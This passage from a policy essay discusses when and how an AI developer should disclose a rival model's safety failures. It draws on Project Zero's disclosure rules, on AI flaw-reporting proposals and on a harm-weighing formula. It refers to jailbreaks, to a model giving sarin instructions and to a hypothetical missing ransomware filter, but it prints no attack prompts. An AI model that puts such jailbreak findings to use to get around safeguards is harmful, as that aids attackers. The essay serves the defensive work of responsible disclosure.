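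A nonprofit that receives a subpoena can ask a court to narrow or cancel it, but the nonprofit needs a lawyer and must search its records even if it has done nothing wrong. Subpoenas therefore raise *c*, the cost of disclosure in the earlier algebra, for accurate critics as much as for dishonest ones. The burden is far heavier for a small group than for a rival developer with its own legal department.

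Critics have better protection against lawsuits over what they publish. California courts can dismiss weak suits over public speech early and make the company that sued pay the critic's legal fees. Musk's social network, X, sued the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after it reported on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had broken X's terms by collecting posts with an automated tool. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

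The EU adopted a directive against such lawsuits in 2024, but it covers only cases with a cross-border element. More important for AI developers, California's protection doesn't cover factual claims that a seller makes to customers about a competitor's products. A nonprofit that published a test of Grok could use the protection, but OpenAI could not if it put the same result in a sales pitch for ChatGPT.

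## When should a developer go public, and in what order should it tell people?

A developer that may lawfully publish a rival's fault still has to decide when to publish and whom to tell first. Security researchers have faced the same choice over software flaws for about thirty years. Many practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker first and publish only after it has had enough time to respond (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*).

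Researchers disagree about how long to wait before going public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives every company the same deadline. It is the closest precedent for an AI developer that finds a problem at a rival.

### Project Zero's rules

Google Project Zero (2019) explains the rules on a page it last updated in July 2025:

1. The team privately sends the maker a detailed technical report and the date on which it will publish.
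2. The maker has 90 days to release a fix. If it does so, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it.
3. If the maker commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline, the team may wait for it. Otherwise the team publishes on day 90.
4. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.
5. If the maker refuses to fix the flaw, the team publishes the details along with its own assessment of the refusal.

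The page lists ten exceptions. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers, which Google kept private for 216 days. Four others involved flaws that attackers were already using.

In July 2025 Google Project Zero added an early public notice. About a week after each report, it now names the maker and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but publishes nothing about the flaw itself. Willis (2025) explained that fixes often stall between the company that makes a component and the companies that build it into their products, and that the notice alerts those companies to expect a fix. He conceded that it would bring unwelcome attention to makers whose products aren't built into other companies' products. The change began as a trial, but the team was still adding entries to its *Reporting Transparency* page in November 2026,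 including reports to Apple with deadlines in late January.

By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. The team's totals imply that the rate was about 83% before the 14-day extension began in February 2015, and it has been 96.9% since. The extension accounts for much of the increase, because makers fixed only 84.5% of the later flaws within the original 90 days.

Google's researchers had previously let makers set the timetable, and many fixes took more than six months, while some never came. After the deadlines began, one maker responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Google's own figures, and some makers might have improved anyway, but these results show that a fixed deadline is workable.

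### Microsoft's objection

In January 2015 Google published a flaw in a Microsoft product two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He argued that criminals exploit almost none of the flaws that researchers report privately and makers then fix, but do much more damage with flaws that become public before a fix. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, since researchers sometimes publish early because attackers already know about a flaw. Microsoft's own policy allowed early publication in that case and when a maker didn't respond.

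Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) accused Microsoft of having forced a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier. But Google accepted part of Microsoft's complaint and introduced the 14-day extension the next month. It still gives the example of a monthly update due two days after the deadline. At the same time, Google (2015) applied the 90-day deadline to the rest of the company, arguing that attackers invest more than defenders in finding flaws and often know about them already.

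In *Google Discloses Details of an Unpatched Microsoft Vulnerability* (Schneier on Security, 2017), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that the threat of publication makes companies fix their software, but he wondered what competitive pressure Google's team was under to find embarrassing flaws in competitors' products. A fixed deadline prevents Google from giving itself more time than it gives Microsoft, and Project Zero normally doesn't warn Google's product teams about flaws in other companies' software before it publishes. But Google still chooses which products to examine. A reader commenting on *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025) noted that half of the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products, which is evidence that the team doesn't look only at competitors.

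### What carries over to AI

A missing filter on a closed model is much like a software flaw, except that the developer can often fix it in hours and every user gets the fix at once. Waiting 90 days to disclose it would be far too long, and the developer would not need to wait another 30 days for users to install the fix.

A developer can change a closed model without telling anyone. Grok 4 gave instructions for making sarin one week and refused the next. Anyone who notifies a rival should first save dated prompts and outputs, and preferably have an outsider reproduce the behavior, because it may soon be impossible to repeat.

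Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't fix their copies, so private notice is most useful before the release.

A developer that skipped its safety tests can run them late, but that doesn't fix the lapse or change what it knew at launch. Telling the developer early may even help it hide the problem, by giving it time to run the tests and publish the results without dates. In such a case, the first person to tell is an official who can order the company to keep its records. If a system card is missing, a day or two is enough time to ask whether it exists somewhere before going public, because anyone can already see the gap and publicising it doesn't help attackers.

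Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw rarely helps attackers, because its reports usually describe only one part of a working attack and building the rest takes skill and money. That argument is much weaker for AI, because someone who reads a published jailbreak may only have to paste it into a chatbot. An AI developer can publish the result and hold back the prompts, but then it should give them to an independent tester so that readers don't have to rely on the developer's word alone.

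### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a counterpart to coordinated disclosure for flaws in machine-learning models, including flaws unrelated to security. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests centres that would pass reports to whoever needs them. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity. The paper also recommends standard report forms, rules for testers, and legal protection for those who follow the rules in good faith.

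Nothing like this is standard practice yet. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. It found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

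They then built a form that sends one report to many organisations, so a developer could use it to tell a rival, other affected companies and a neutral coordinator at the same time. Users state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form redirects reports involving such material because merely possessing the evidence can be illegal. Only six fields are compulsory. The form accepts any kind of flaw, an approach based partly on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up fixes. It is also designed for problems with AI systems, so it would be poorly suited to a complaint that a company skipped its tests.

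In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed a framework in which developers report about themselves to governments, experts and each other. They suggested removing a developer's name from reports its competitors receive, though the details of a test may reveal it. Developers could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually for reporting in good faith. They left open whether reports should be due a certain number of weeks before release or when a model reaches a certain level of capability.

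They also wrote that a government body receiving such reports must be able to keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what it learns and remain impartial. A developer can use the same four criteria to decide where to report a rival. A department in a public dispute with the developer or its rival would not be impartial.

Kolt and colleagues noted that some developers committed in 2023, through the Frontier Model Forum, to share information with companies and governments. The Forum's later information-sharing agreement doesn't cover broken promises.

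### What experts thought in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts to rate 50 practices for companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Fifty-one replied, about half of them from those companies. The table shows four of the practices.

| A developer should... | Agreed | Disagreed | Neither, or didn't know | Respondents |
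| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other developers | 96.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 51 |
| Share information about security threats and incidents with other developers | 92.1% | 0% | 7.9% | 38 |
| Let other developers' researchers scrutinise powerful models before release | 59.0% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 39 |
| Notify other developers before releasing powerful models | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.7% | 38 |

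Notifying other developers had the lowest average rating of all 50 practices, mostly because the experts were unsure about it rather than opposed to it. They were much keener on sharing news of failures than release plans. Schuett and colleagues did not ask them why, or whether a developer should expose a competitor. The survey took place in spring 2023, more than three years before the break-ins of summer 2026, so opinions may have changed.

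### Is there a duty to disclose?

A duty to disclose could mean telling someone who can act on the danger, or it could mean telling the public.

The simplest reason to tell someone is to prevent harm. An email to a rival's safety team takes little effort and might stop an attack. The rival may be responsible for the danger, but that is a poor excuse for withholding an easy warning from the people at risk.

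Informed consent is another argument for going public. A hospital that uses a model can't weigh a risk it has never heard of, and a system card misleads it by describing a safeguard that isn't in place. Disclosure does less for bystanders, who never chose to use the model and can't opt out of its effects. They can still ask officials to act, but only if they know about the danger.

A duty would also require a developer to treat its own faults and its rivals' alike. If it always publishes after a fixed period, it can't hold back news of a rival's fault until the week of that rival's share sale. It could still search harder for faults in its rivals' models, as Schneier worried Google might, but publishing a list of every model it tested, including those that passed, would make such bias easier to notice.

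The most serious objection is that outsiders often have poor evidence. A duty to publish every suspicion would produce many false accusations, which hurt innocent companies and weaken deterrence. This is a good reason to require strong evidence for a public accusation, but a developer can ask its rival about a suspicion without accusing anyone.

The tester also risks retaliation. A rival can cut off the tester's access, sue, or look for faults in the tester's own work, though that search may benefit the public. Reporting through a neutral body would help. For example, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates the response to software flaws that affect several companies, accepts anonymous reports. Small developers will still need legal protection because they have more to lose from a lawsuit.

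Developers might also stop cooperating if anything a visitor finds could become public. But OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to publication before their 2025 tests, and they nearly arranged more tests a year later.

Disclosure can help attackers, which is a reason to withhold prompts and technical details. It can also speed up a race by revealing how capable a rival's model is, or give other developers an excuse to use their competitor clauses. A developer can reduce the risk of speeding up a race by publishing that a safeguard failed and giving the capability scores only to governments. It has less control over how competitors use the news, which is another reason to be sure the charge is true.

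Taken together, the objections do little to excuse complete silence about a serious danger. They do justify caution about telling the public first.

### How to decide

Suppose a fault does harm *d* each day, and a developer gives its rival *N* days' private notice before publishing. The notice gets the fault fixed with probability *r*. If it fails, the developer publishes anyway, *N* days later than it could have. Publishing before a fix does extra harm *A* by alerting attackers. Assuming that a willing rival works equally fast whether it hears privately or publicly, private notice does less harm when

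(1 − *r*)*dN* < *rA*.

The left side is the expected harm from waiting for a rival that does nothing, and the right side is the harm avoided by not alerting attackers. If *d* is 1, *N* is 14, *r* is 0.8 and *A* is 5, the two sides are 2.8 and 4, so the developer should give notice. If *r* falls to 0.5, the sides become 7 and 2.5, so publishing at once does less harm. But cutting the notice to three days reduces the left side to 1.5, so giving notice is better again if three days is long enough for a fix. A developer that doubts its rival will act should consider a shorter deadline before giving up on notice.

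Notice also gives the rival a chance to point out a mistake. If the charge is true with probability *t*, and a false public charge would do harm *F* that a private conversation would prevent, the condition becomes

*t*(1 − *r*)*dN* < *trA* + (1 − *t*)*F*.

In the 14-day case, with *r* at 0.5 and *F* at 20, a developer that is 90% sure should publish at once, because the first side of the inequality (6.3) is larger than the second (4.25). At 80%, the first side is smaller (5.6 against 6), so the developer should give notice first.

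Nobody will know these quantities precisely, and the formula ignores the possibility that the rival will hide evidence. It still suggests an order in which to do things:

1. Save the evidence and ask an outsider to reproduce it.
2. If people are in immediate danger, tell the rival and an authority that can act on the same day. Warn the public too if people can protect themselves.
3. If the proof is in the rival's own records, go to a regulator that can demand them before alerting the rival.
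4. Otherwise tell the rival privately and give it a publication date, which should be sooner if the daily harm is greater or the rival is less likely to respond.
5. Publish on that date, leaving out anything that would help attackers exploit an unfixed fault.

### A missing safeguard

Suppose a rival has released a closed model and claimed in its system card that a filter blocks requests for ransomware, the software criminals use to lock up a victim's files. A developer's testers send the model 100 such requests, and it fulfils 83.

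The testers should first look for an innocent explanation. The filter might cover the rival's app but not its API, and the card might say so. The rival might also have agreed to relax the filters on the testers' account, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other. If an outsider with an ordinary account gets the same result, the evidence is strong.

The rival can probably restore the filter quickly, and publicity would attract criminals while it is missing. The developer should therefore tell the rival privately and allow perhaps seven days before publishing, which is Project Zero's deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If the rival restores the filter on day three, the developer should still publish, because customers had relied on a false claim. Each case in the table changes one fact from this example.

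| What is different | Whom to tell first | When to tell the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The rival | After the fix, or after seven days |
| Criminals are already using the model for ransomware | The rival and a cybersecurity agency | Within about a day, without the prompts |
| The rival refuses to restore the filter | The rival, which already knows | As soon as it refuses, without the prompts |
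| The missing filter was for biological weapons | The rival and a government biosecurity agency | After the fix; before it, only if the agency agrees that a warning would help |
| The only evidence is a former employee's word | The state attorney general | Only if tests or documents confirm it |
| Anyone can download the model's weights | The rival and a cybersecurity agency | After a few days, in which defenders can prepare |
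| The developer's own model has the same gap | The rival, while the developer fixes its own model | When both are fixed, or after seven days, naming both |

When criminals already know about the gap, they learn little from publicity, so *A* is small and *d* is large. A refusal reduces *r* almost to zero, so there is nothing to gain by waiting.

The biological case is harder because the danger increases both *d* and *A*. A missing filter could help someone start an epidemic, and so could a headline saying that it is missing. The headline wouldn't help ordinary customers protect themselves, but an agency can press the rival to take the model offline. When the danger is more severe, the developer should therefore tell the government sooner, but not necessarily the public. If both the rival and the agency ignored the warning, the developer could then apply pressure only by going public.

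The former employee's evidence may also include trade secrets the developer can't lawfully use. The attorney general can demand the rival's records and find out whether anyone ever built the filter. If nobody did, the rival is missing a safeguard and has also made a false statement, which adding the filter now would not fix.

### What the statement should contain

In the original case, after the rival had restored the filter, the developer might publish something like this:

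> Between 2 and 4 March, our testers sent 100 requests for ransomware to the model through an ordinary paid account. It fulfilled 83. According to the system card, dated 20 February, a filter blocks such requests. An independent laboratory repeated our test, and the model fulfilled 79. We tested only in English, and we do not know how long the filter was missing. We told the company on 5 March. It replied that a faulty update had switched the filter off, and it restored the filter on 8 March. We sell a competing model, which fulfilled 6 of the same requests. We wrote the requests ourselves, and they may favour our model. We are publishing all the requests today, and we will list any corrections at the top of this page.

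The dates and counts let readers check the charge, and the independent test means they don't have to trust a competitor. The developer admits what it doesn't know, so nobody can fairly read the statement as accusing the rival of lying. It also includes the rival's full explanation, even though that makes the story less damaging.

The developer's result for its own model shows that it applied the same standard to itself. If that model had fulfilled 60 requests, the developer should have published that number just as prominently. A developer that hasn't run the test on its own model should do so before it accuses anyone.

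The promise to correct errors does little good unless corrections reach the people who read the original disclosure. If the developer briefed journalists about the missing filter and later finds that its testers used an outdated version of the model, it should call the same journalists back.
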